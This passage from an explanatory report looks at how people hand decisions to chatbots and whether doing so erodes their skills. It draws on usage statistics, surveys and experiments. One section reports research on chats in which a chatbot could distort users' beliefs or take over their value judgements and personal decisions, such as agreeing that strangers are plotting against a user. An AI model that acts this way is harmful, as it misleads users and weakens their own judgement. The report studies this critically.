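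The 20%, which the FCA translated into 11 million UK adults, is about ten times the share who give AI continuing access today, but people often don't do what they tell a survey they would probably do. Each respondent also saw the three versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have made the last one seem more extreme. *The Mills Review*, the regulator's 2026 report on AI in finance, predicts that people will delegate more but concludes that full autonomy is unlikely to suit British attitudes or current rules.

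Future surveys will also have to distinguish between people handing over more decisions and existing services being relabelled as AI. One of the imaginary services moves money between accounts according to rules the customer has set. A bank can do that with a simple instruction to top up one account when its balance falls below £100. If banks start calling such transfers AI, the number of people who let AI move their money could rise by millions without anyone handing over another decision.

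## What do chatbot records show about decisions handed to AI?

People mostly use chatbots to get information and advice, or to have something written, drawn or coded. The companies that run the chatbots know this from chat records, which cover far more people than any experiment and don't depend on what users remember or admit. But the records don't show what people do outside the chat. Someone who asks "Should I take the job?" leaves the same record whether they follow the answer, ignore it or have already accepted the job.

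OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish figures on what people use their chatbots for. Neither has a category for decisions that users hand over, so readers have to judge how closely each published category matches that description.

### How researchers study chats without reading them

OpenAI publishes its figures under the name Signals. OpenAI's guide to the first version explains how the company turns private chats into public percentages:

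1. **Sampling.** Researchers draw a fixed number of messages from each month.
2. **Labelling.** Software removes personal details, and a language model sorts each message into categories by following written instructions.
3. **Counting.** OpenAI publishes only totals, such as the share of a month's messages that are about writing.
4. **Adding noise.** OpenAI changes the counts by small random amounts, so that nobody can use the totals to learn about a particular message.

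The first version used 100,000 messages a month. Version 3.0, released in October 2026, uses a million, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). With that many messages, sampling error would rarely shift a share by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Labelling mistakes matter more than sampling error because a bigger sample doesn't reduce them. If half of all messages are questions and the model mislabels one in ten of them as requests to do something, the published share of questions will be five percentage points too low.

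The trend can still be roughly right if the model makes the same mistakes every month, but a change of method can distort it. Version 3.0 also revised the figures for earlier months, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. OpenAI's original study put the share of messages unrelated to work at more than 70% by June 2025. In the revised series, that share rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Joining the old figures to the new ones would wrongly suggest that personal use had fallen since 2025.

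Signals leaves out company accounts, users under 18, people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their chats, and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It counts messages, not people or decisions, so heavy users count for more.

### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI's labelling model sorts each message by what the user wants:

- **Asking:** facts, explanations or advice, including help with making a decision.
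- **Doing:** a task for ChatGPT to perform, such as drafting an email or writing code.
- **Expressing:** neither of these, as when someone shares a feeling.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* introduced the largest study of ChatGPT use as of September 2025. According to Sherwood News, the study classified 49% of messages as asking and 40% as doing, which leaves 11% for expressing.

Counting the 40% as delegation and the 49% as people making up their own minds would be wrong, as the table shows. The first, second and fourth messages in it are close to examples in OpenAI's instructions, and the other two are invented.

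| Message | Label | What the user may hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Who was president after Lincoln? | Asking | Looking up a fact |
| What should I look for in a health plan? | Asking | Deciding what to compare |
| Which of these two health plans should I take? | Asking | The choice itself |
| Make this email more formal | Doing | The wording |
| Plan my meals for the week | Doing | Many small choices |

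Having ChatGPT polish an email adds to the "doing" share, but letting it pick a health plan does not, even though that delegates far more. On the scale of decision authority, "asking" covers both "inform" and "shape". "Doing" mostly means producing text, images or code, so it doesn't match the "act" level, where the software moves money or cancels a subscription.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the public page for browsing the figures, defines asking as "seeking information or clarification", so a reader would not guess that the category also includes requests for advice.

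OpenAI also sorts messages by topic, but the topics don't separate facts from advice either. Asking which headphones to buy counts as seeking information, as do questions about history. Asking about getting fit counts as practical guidance, as does tutoring. Asking whether to leave a partner would probably count as self-expression, along with greetings and role play.

### The newest ChatGPT figures

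The revised series covers 27 months. These are the shares that Rijo reports for the first and last of them:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic of ChatGPT messages in every month since March 2025, but its share has risen by only two percentage points. It leads mainly because writing's share has fallen by almost 13 points. About one message in five is for looking things up (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). People may be asking for much more advice in total because far more of them now use ChatGPT, but advice hasn't come to dominate the average user's messages.

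OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT perform a task or create something at work as outside it. Outside work, asking was the largest category. This finding compares settings at work and outside it, so it does not show the shift over time that the title suggests.

The decline in work messages would push the overall "doing" share down. Suppose doing makes up a constant 60% of work messages and 25% of the rest. As work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of all messages, doing would fall from 43% to 36% of the total, even though people used ChatGPT exactly as before in both settings. A yearly measure therefore needs to track work and private messages separately.

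For work messages, OpenAI also records the type of activity. Making decisions and solving problems was the most common type in the US, at 21.6% of work messages in the first quarter of 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*. This figure is a share of messages, not of decisions made by ChatGPT. It includes uses such as a manager asking for the arguments against a plan and then deciding alone.

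The growth in requests for advice is more informative. They rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work messages in a year, while messages about computer tasks fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. That fall explains little of the rise in advice. A drop in one category's share raises the others' shares, but this one alone would have brought advice to only about 5.8%.

Individual users also do more with ChatGPT over time. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The count of task types is a running total, so it cannot fall. Neither figure shows whether people let ChatGPT influence their decisions more or just asked it more questions.

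### Chats that users donated

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan gave directly to the researchers. The 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026. Unlike OpenAI's published totals, these histories let researchers read the chats and follow the same person for years.

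Asking was the most common category in all four countries, but its share slowly declined. Doing stayed roughly flat except in Nigeria, where it rose. Expressing grew from a few percent to about a fifth of conversations.

These changes weren't simply due to new users joining. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 people with their last three, typically 20 months later. In the average person's chats, the share of expressing rose by 13.7 points, while asking fell by 10.6 and doing fell by 3.0. These people didn't hand over a larger share of tasks as they got used to ChatGPT.

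The growth in expressing is less certain, because the labelling model often got that category wrong. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, and the model's labels matched 81% of the time. Only 35 of every 100 conversations the model labelled as expressing were correct, and it found 78% of the true cases, so there were about 45 true cases for every 100 it labelled. If the whole collection has similar errors, a reported share of 20% is really about 9%.

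Most of the mislabelled conversations were requests with a lot of personal detail. When the researchers read 100 "expressing" conversations from each country, nearly all contained a request. One person in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who stopped replying, and asked what to do.

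People who describe their circumstances and ask what to do are probably closer to handing over a decision than people who ask for a fact. If the model classifies many of their messages as "expressing", the decline in "asking" is partly due to people phrasing their questions more personally, and requests for advice could even have risen.

The percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because this study labelled whole conversations and defined "expressing" differently. Its participants were people who did small paid jobs online, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses a much larger US collection of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations, which volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. About one in ten was mainly about health.

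### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people divide work with Claude, the company's chatbot. It counts a chat as automation if Claude does the task largely by itself. A chat counts as augmentation if the user and Claude work together, for example by refining a draft over several rounds, or if the user wants to learn something or have their own work checked. In the purest form of automation, called a directive chat, the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the job with little further discussion.

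By February 2026, augmentation accounted for 53% of chats, so automation was below half. Directive chats had risen from 27% to 39% of the total in 2025, which had looked like rapid growth in delegation.

Augmentation's share of chats can rise without people delegating less, because delegated work may move from chats to agents. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that most people had used Claude for conversation a year earlier, but now increasingly gave it long tasks to carry out as an agent. If 50 of 100 chats are automation and 20 of those move to an agent, automation falls from 50% to 37.5% of chats. Signals similarly misses work that moves to Codex, which it excludes.

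Like an "act" request, a directive one such as "Translate this letter" may hand over work without handing over a decision.

### How much Claude decides for itself

The June 2026 report comes closer to measuring delegation. A language model rated how much freedom Claude had to make its own decisions in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations scored lowest, because the request largely determines the result. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest, because Claude has to choose among many possible designs.

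Anthropic then compared conversations that produced the same kind of output in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in either ordinary chat or Cowork, another product for longer tasks. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points.

About a third of that gap arose because people used Claude Code to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more of the same tasks. Blog posts are the clearest example. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session had one human prompt.

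Better models don't fully explain the difference. Anthropic's more powerful Opus models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of the other conversations. When both groups used the mid-sized Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. Claude Code may encourage people to delegate, but people who like to delegate may also choose it. Anthropic would have to assign people to products at random to separate these explanations.

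If the product affects how much people delegate, delegation could grow quickly without any change in how much they trust AI. A company could increase delegation just by making an agent the default.

The autonomy scale measures how many choices Claude makes while producing something, not how much those choices matter to the user. Designing a birthday party quiz could score high, while a one-word answer to "Should I sell my house?" could score low, even if the user then sells the house. A translation also scores low, although a user who doesn't know the language has to accept it unchecked.

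Requests like the house-selling one are more common in personal chats, which most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), whereas work chats most often produced documents. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when more people sought emotional support, medical answers and investment advice. The 22% figure is a reasonable starting point for measuring how often people take personal decisions to Claude, but it also includes suggestions that the user never followed.

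### When users hand over personal judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied the chats in which delegation could do most harm. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million Claude chats from one week in December 2025 and looked for three ways in which a chat could lead users away from the facts or from their own values:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that strangers are plotting against them.
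- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves personally important decisions or actions largely to Claude.

The study mainly measured the potential for distortion, because a chat rarely shows what the user truly values. A small model first removed chats with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for distortion in each remaining chat as none, mild, moderate or severe.

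Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at about 1 chat in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000.

Moderate cases of action distortion matter more for measuring delegation than severe ones. A case was severe only if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. It was moderate if the user regularly delegated some significant decisions or kept asking "what should I do". About 0.9% of the sample, or 13,172 chats, had moderate or severe potential for action distortion. That is more than for reality distortion (7,200) or value judgements (7,883), although action distortion was the rarest of the three at the severe level.

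Even the 0.9% figure leaves out most everyday delegation. Sharma and colleagues counted help with low-stakes or technical tasks as "none", so their figure would exclude someone who let Claude choose every film and laptop. They also point out that deferring to others isn't harmful in itself, and that a person who navigates by GPS instead of the stars hasn't lost power over their life.

The rates were much higher in personal chats. About 8% of chats on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, the subject of about 40% of all chats. An average across all chats therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use the chatbot.

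In chats with potential for action distortion, Claude most often wrote text the user could use unchanged, usually for a personal relationship. Some users had it write romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They accepted the text with few or no changes and came back for the next message. These descriptions come from a language model's summaries of groups of similar chats, so individual details may not be exact.

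The labels are only moderately precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is an easy test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every chat "mild" would pass it for all but the severe cases. The first filter also missed roughly a tenth of the chats it should have sent to the second model. Sharma and colleagues therefore present their rates as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

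### Is this kind of delegation growing?

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary chats for long, so the researchers used chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps longer. They analysed more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

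The rate rose partly because users discussed riskier subjects more often, but it also rose within those subjects. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though it continued for months.

Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or the mix of rated chats may have changed. If better models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, and personal chats would have made up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common overall. The trend is therefore a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that people in general are handing over more personal decisions.

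Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to chats with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so people seem to like the advice when they get it. Ratings were lower than average when the chat contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret.

This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, to choose among Claude's replies to 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't much change the rate of disempowering ones, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged Claude to take over users' judgement nor discouraged it from doing so.

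### What happens after the chat

Researchers can observe a decision in these records only if the user comes back and describes it. In 0.018% of chats, about 1 in 5,600, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then expressed regret in words such as "it wasn't me".

The true rate is probably higher, because few people who regret following a chatbot's advice will return to the same chat to say so. The figure also counts only cases that went wrong, so it leaves out someone who sends a message Claude wrote and is happy with the reply, even though that person delegated just as much.

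Long chats aren't a reliable sign of delegation either. A user may argue with a chatbot for 40 messages and then reject its advice, while another asks one question, reads "yes" and acts on it. Only the second user let the software decide, but that chat looks trivial in the records. Studies of health and financial chats have the same problem.

Surveys can fill some of the gaps in chatbot records. Anthropic used privacy-protecting methods to link survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their recent sessions. The people who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the coming year. They were also the most optimistic about what this would mean for their pay and job security. The survey focused on work, so it offers little evidence about personal decisions.

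### Young adults who feel dependent

Dependence on a chatbot is also hard to recognise from outside. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. The share among all young adults may be quite different, because the researchers recruited only regular users, through a newsletter for interns and the survey website Prolific.

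Participants described dependence in their own words as a combination of constant use, delegation and a wish to save effort. Those who felt dependent used chatbots more often, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3 for the others. They were also more likely to say that a chatbot's support for their thoughts and feelings influenced how much they used it.

But the people who called themselves dependent didn't score as dependent on existing questionnaires. Many of these questionnaires borrow from addiction research, so they may miss people who don't crave a chatbot but leave many choices to it. Some participants may also have used "dependent" just to mean that they found chatbots very useful.

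Sharma and colleagues' label for dependence would also miss many of these people. It applied to users who told Claude that they struggled to function without it, including some who asked whether to shower or eat first. A student who lets ChatGPT pick their courses but never mentions relying on it would not fit that description.

Frequency of use is easier to record, but it is a rough indicator at best. In Milton and colleagues' survey it had a correlation of 0.53 with feeling dependent, and a programmer may use a chatbot all day without letting it make any personal decisions. Participants also described losing abilities and confidence through their dependence on chatbots, but the survey didn't test what they could still do unaided.

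## Do people lose skills when they hand over decisions?

People who let a chatbot supply the answers while they practise usually learn less than people who work the answers out themselves. It is less clear that people lose skills they already have. Some young adults who felt dependent on chatbots said their abilities had suffered, but people can misjudge their own abilities, so researchers need to test what people can do without a chatbot.

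### Three effects that look alike

Drivers may get lost without a navigation app because they have forgotten how to find their way or never learned. They may also get lost while using the app because they followed a bad instruction. Researchers need different evidence to identify each of these three effects.

| Effect | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A driver who used to know the city can't cross it without the app | Tests without the tool before and after a period of use, and a comparison group that didn't use it |
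| Never acquiring a skill | A driver who has always used the app never learns the city | Learners assigned at random to use the tool or not, then a test without it |
| Doing worse only while the tool is on | A driver takes a closed road because the app suggested it | The same task with and without the tool |

Skill atrophy is a decline in what a person can do unaided after relying on a system. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient even though many of them together erode the skill.

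The experiments in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists measured how well they read scans while using AI. They don't show whether using AI makes radiologists worse at reading scans without it.

Chat records can't replace testing people without the tool. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that these records capture tasks and outputs but not whether users are becoming better at doing the tasks alone. Surveys of confidence have a similar weakness. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and inferred "skill erosion" partly from their growing use of AI and their low confidence in solving complex problems alone (63.6% in the last round). But people may also lose confidence because they now compare themselves with a very good machine.

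### Finding the way without GPS

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They used interviews to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had everyone search for objects in two virtual mazes without a navigation aid.

In one maze, 12 paths led away from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the distance. People saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had memorised "go left when I see the pyramids" would now go wrong, while someone who had learned where the path was relative to the landmarks could still find the object.

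People who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse on five of 11 measures, such as drawing a map of a maze and noticing landmarks. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS use could account for only about 4–7% of the differences between people on those measures.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline on three of the 11 measures, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.68. This is closer to evidence of atrophy, because the researchers followed the same people over time. But they hadn't planned the follow-up, and 13 people are too few for reliable estimates. The correlation for the number of landmarks noticed, one of the other eight measures, was −0.57, but the data were compatible with any value from −0.95 to 0.61.

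People with a poor spatial memory might also use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this, noting that heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. However, those ratings didn't reliably predict performance. They had no detectable relationship with scores in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse after the paths changed. Someone with a poor spatial memory could therefore have relied on GPS for years without rating their sense of direction as poor.

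Later studies have found similar links but haven't settled what causes them. According to *How is GPS used?*, people who depend more on GPS tend to be more anxious about finding their way, worse at imagining objects from another angle and slower to learn the layout of new places. Poor navigators may depend on GPS more, and depending on it may also make them worse. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask a random half of a group of drivers to stop using GPS for several months, then test how well everyone navigates without it.

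There is better evidence that people who follow GPS directions don't learn the route in the first place. Dahmani and Bohbot cite several studies in which people guided by GPS learned less about a route than people who travelled it with a map, with no aid or after someone had shown them the way. In one experiment described in *Smartphones and Cognition*, Burnett and Lee had experienced drivers cross a virtual neighbourhood. Half could study a map for as long as they liked before setting off, while the others saw it for 20 seconds and then followed voice directions. The researchers then tested how well both groups knew the area. Because the map group also had more time to study, the experiment measures the combined effect of study time and voice directions.

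### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after, as Sánchez reports.

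A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and both periods were short, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections to the study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The last objection is weaker for advanced growths, because they are rarer, so a study of this size could easily miss a decline.

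A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
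| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but once they stopped using it they did no better than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors showed no clear change. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower detection rate at the end than at the beginning, five had a higher one and two stayed the same, roughly as expected by chance.

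The trial doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

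Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline after a hospital introduced AI. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. These studies make a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy look less likely than it did in 2025, but they don't establish whether doctors do worse on the days in between.

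### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and some of their skills have held up better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different systems.

The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 2% of cases with the autopilot on and 10% when flying by hand from the basic instruments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

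The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Normally, a computer tracks the aircraft along its route and shows its position on a map. Without it, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway with no significant navigation errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, so they hadn't simply forgotten which buttons to press. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

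The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five of the 16 didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing. The result fits this explanation, but less attentive pilots might also make more errors for other reasons.

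The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how well they navigated earlier in their careers. All 16 said they had received considerable training in the older navigation methods, and none still practised them, so forgetting is a plausible explanation. In a 1971 experiment that supports this explanation, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' handling of the controls held up well, but their recall of procedures and awareness of position got much worse. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, while a pilot who uses automation can still follow what it is doing.

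A driver who follows voice directions still steers, brakes and reads the traffic, but no longer plans the route or keeps track of where they are. If drivers lose skills the way pilots do, they are more likely to get worse at planning routes and keeping track of their location than at handling the car.

### Learning with a chatbot

Experiments on learning are more convincing because researchers can randomly assign who gets the tool. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some students practised with a version of ChatGPT that would give answers, some with a tutoring version that gave hints, and the rest without AI. All the students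 then took a test without AI.

| Group | Problems solved in practice, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives answers | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% more | No different |

These figures come from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that both chatbots worked very well. Students who used AI also tended to overestimate what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so asking them would have been misleading too.

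In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a smaller experiment with 52 programmers as part of research at Anthropic. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

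Shen and Tamkin analyzed screen recordings and identified six ways people used the assistant. Twelve programmers who relied on it heavily to write or repair their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve, who asked it to explain things or asked about concepts and then worked out the code themselves, averaged about 69%, which was about as good as the group without AI. But people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The groups were also tiny. Only two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result, and they scored 86%.

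In early trials for this experiment on one recruitment website, about a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another website and checked screen recordings. An online skill test without such checks could miss a decline in ability, because the people who depend most on AI may be the most tempted to use it.

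### Adults who already know the material

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave US adults a set of fraction problems. Some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% in the group that never had it. Most adults learned fractions at school, so the lower scores can't be a simple failure to learn.

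Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule removed 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the group with it. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% versus 77%.

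The remaining difference came mostly from people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The three groups had done about equally well on the first test.

A session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to erase anyone's knowledge of fractions. The people without AI had just solved 11 problems and were warmed up, while many of the AI users had been copying answers. The AI users may also have been annoyed to lose the assistant, and they faced no penalty for wrong answers. The experiment shows that relying on AI can leave people less ready to work alone a few minutes later, but not that they lost the skill.

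*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. As in the other studies, people who asked for help may have found the puzzles harder to begin with.

In the best-known study of chatbots and thinking, Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at recalling their own arguments and showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing. However, Liu and colleagues count it among the studies limited by small samples. People would also be expected to remember less of a text they didn't fully write, and lower brain activity during a task doesn't show that they have lost the ability to do it.

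### What happens over months and years

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the largest long-term study, used 30 months of records for 26,811 schoolchildren in one Chinese county. It compared the change in children's results after they began using AI with the change over the same period among those who never used it.

Six months after starting to use AI, students scored 18% higher on homework and spent about 45 minutes on each assignment instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam.

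The two groups' exam results had followed almost the same trend before some students started using AI, and among students who didn't use it, only five saw their results fall by 20% or more within six months. This makes it less likely that the students who started using AI were already losing interest in school, which would have lowered their results anyway. The start dates are less certain because students reported them from memory, though their teachers asked them to check when they had registered. The entrance exam results are also weaker evidence than the monthly ones, since most students took an entrance exam only once during the study.

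About 81% of the students who used AI seemed to be handing over their homework. They finished faster than the fastest students without AI and got high marks. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The average loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

AI can also help people learn. In a Harvard experiment cited by Strömberg and colleagues, first-year physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than in a class. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* raises the possibility that losses from unguided use could far exceed the gains from tutors like this.

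Long studies of adults are rarer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. People did better with AI help, but the accuracy of their answers before receiving it did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new questions straight after using AI fell from week to week. The study had no group that went without AI for the four weeks, so boredom or harder questions could also explain the fall.

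Fan concludes that nobody has shown that AI is weakening how people develop skills across a whole population, and that existing measurements couldn't show it. These studies also test skills on tasks that have right answers. A student who lets ChatGPT choose their courses may get worse at weighing options, but to test that, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as choosing well.

### When losing a skill is a fair trade

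People gave up many skills to earlier machines without regretting it. Accounting software, for example, took over most of the arithmetic and left accountants more time for tax strategy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* similarly argues that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if they would be less capable alone. It also argues that little evidence so far suggests harm, while a large body of research on earlier technologies suggests the opposite.

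People can get better results by handing over a decision even if they lose some skill. Suppose a driver used to find a good route on 70 of 100 trips. A navigation app finds one 90% of the time, but after years of using it, the driver's own rate has fallen to 50%. If the app works on 95 of 100 trips, the driver gets an average of 88 good routes, 85.5 from the app and 2.5 without it. That is 18 more than before the app, and one fewer than if the driver had kept the old skill.

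That result holds only if trips without the app matter no more than other trips. If the phone loses its signal on the way to a hospital, one bad route could outweigh many good ones. Pilots face an extreme version of this problem, because they tend to take over from automation when something has already gone wrong.

The trade can also fail when the tool never breaks down but is sometimes wrong. Suppose an expert would answer 94 of 100 questions correctly alone, and a program answers 90 correctly. An expert who corrects six of the program's ten mistakes, without rejecting any right answers, ends up with 96. If years of accepting the program's answers leave the expert able to spot only two, the total falls to 92, below the 94 the expert once scored alone.

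The ability to spot mistakes matters more than the ability to do every step by hand. Shen and Tamkin expect that as AI writes more code, programmers will have less need to remember exact commands but will still need to recognise errors. In their experiment, the programmers with AI fell furthest behind those without it at recognising errors.

Recovering a skill is also easier than acquiring one late. *AI as Teammate* recommends bringing back the practice that AI replaced, and Casner and colleagues recommend the same for pilots' navigation. A driver who knew the city before using GPS can refresh that knowledge by switching GPS off on familiar trips, while someone who has always relied on it would have to learn the city from the beginning.

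## Which measures could track a growing share of decisions handed to AI?

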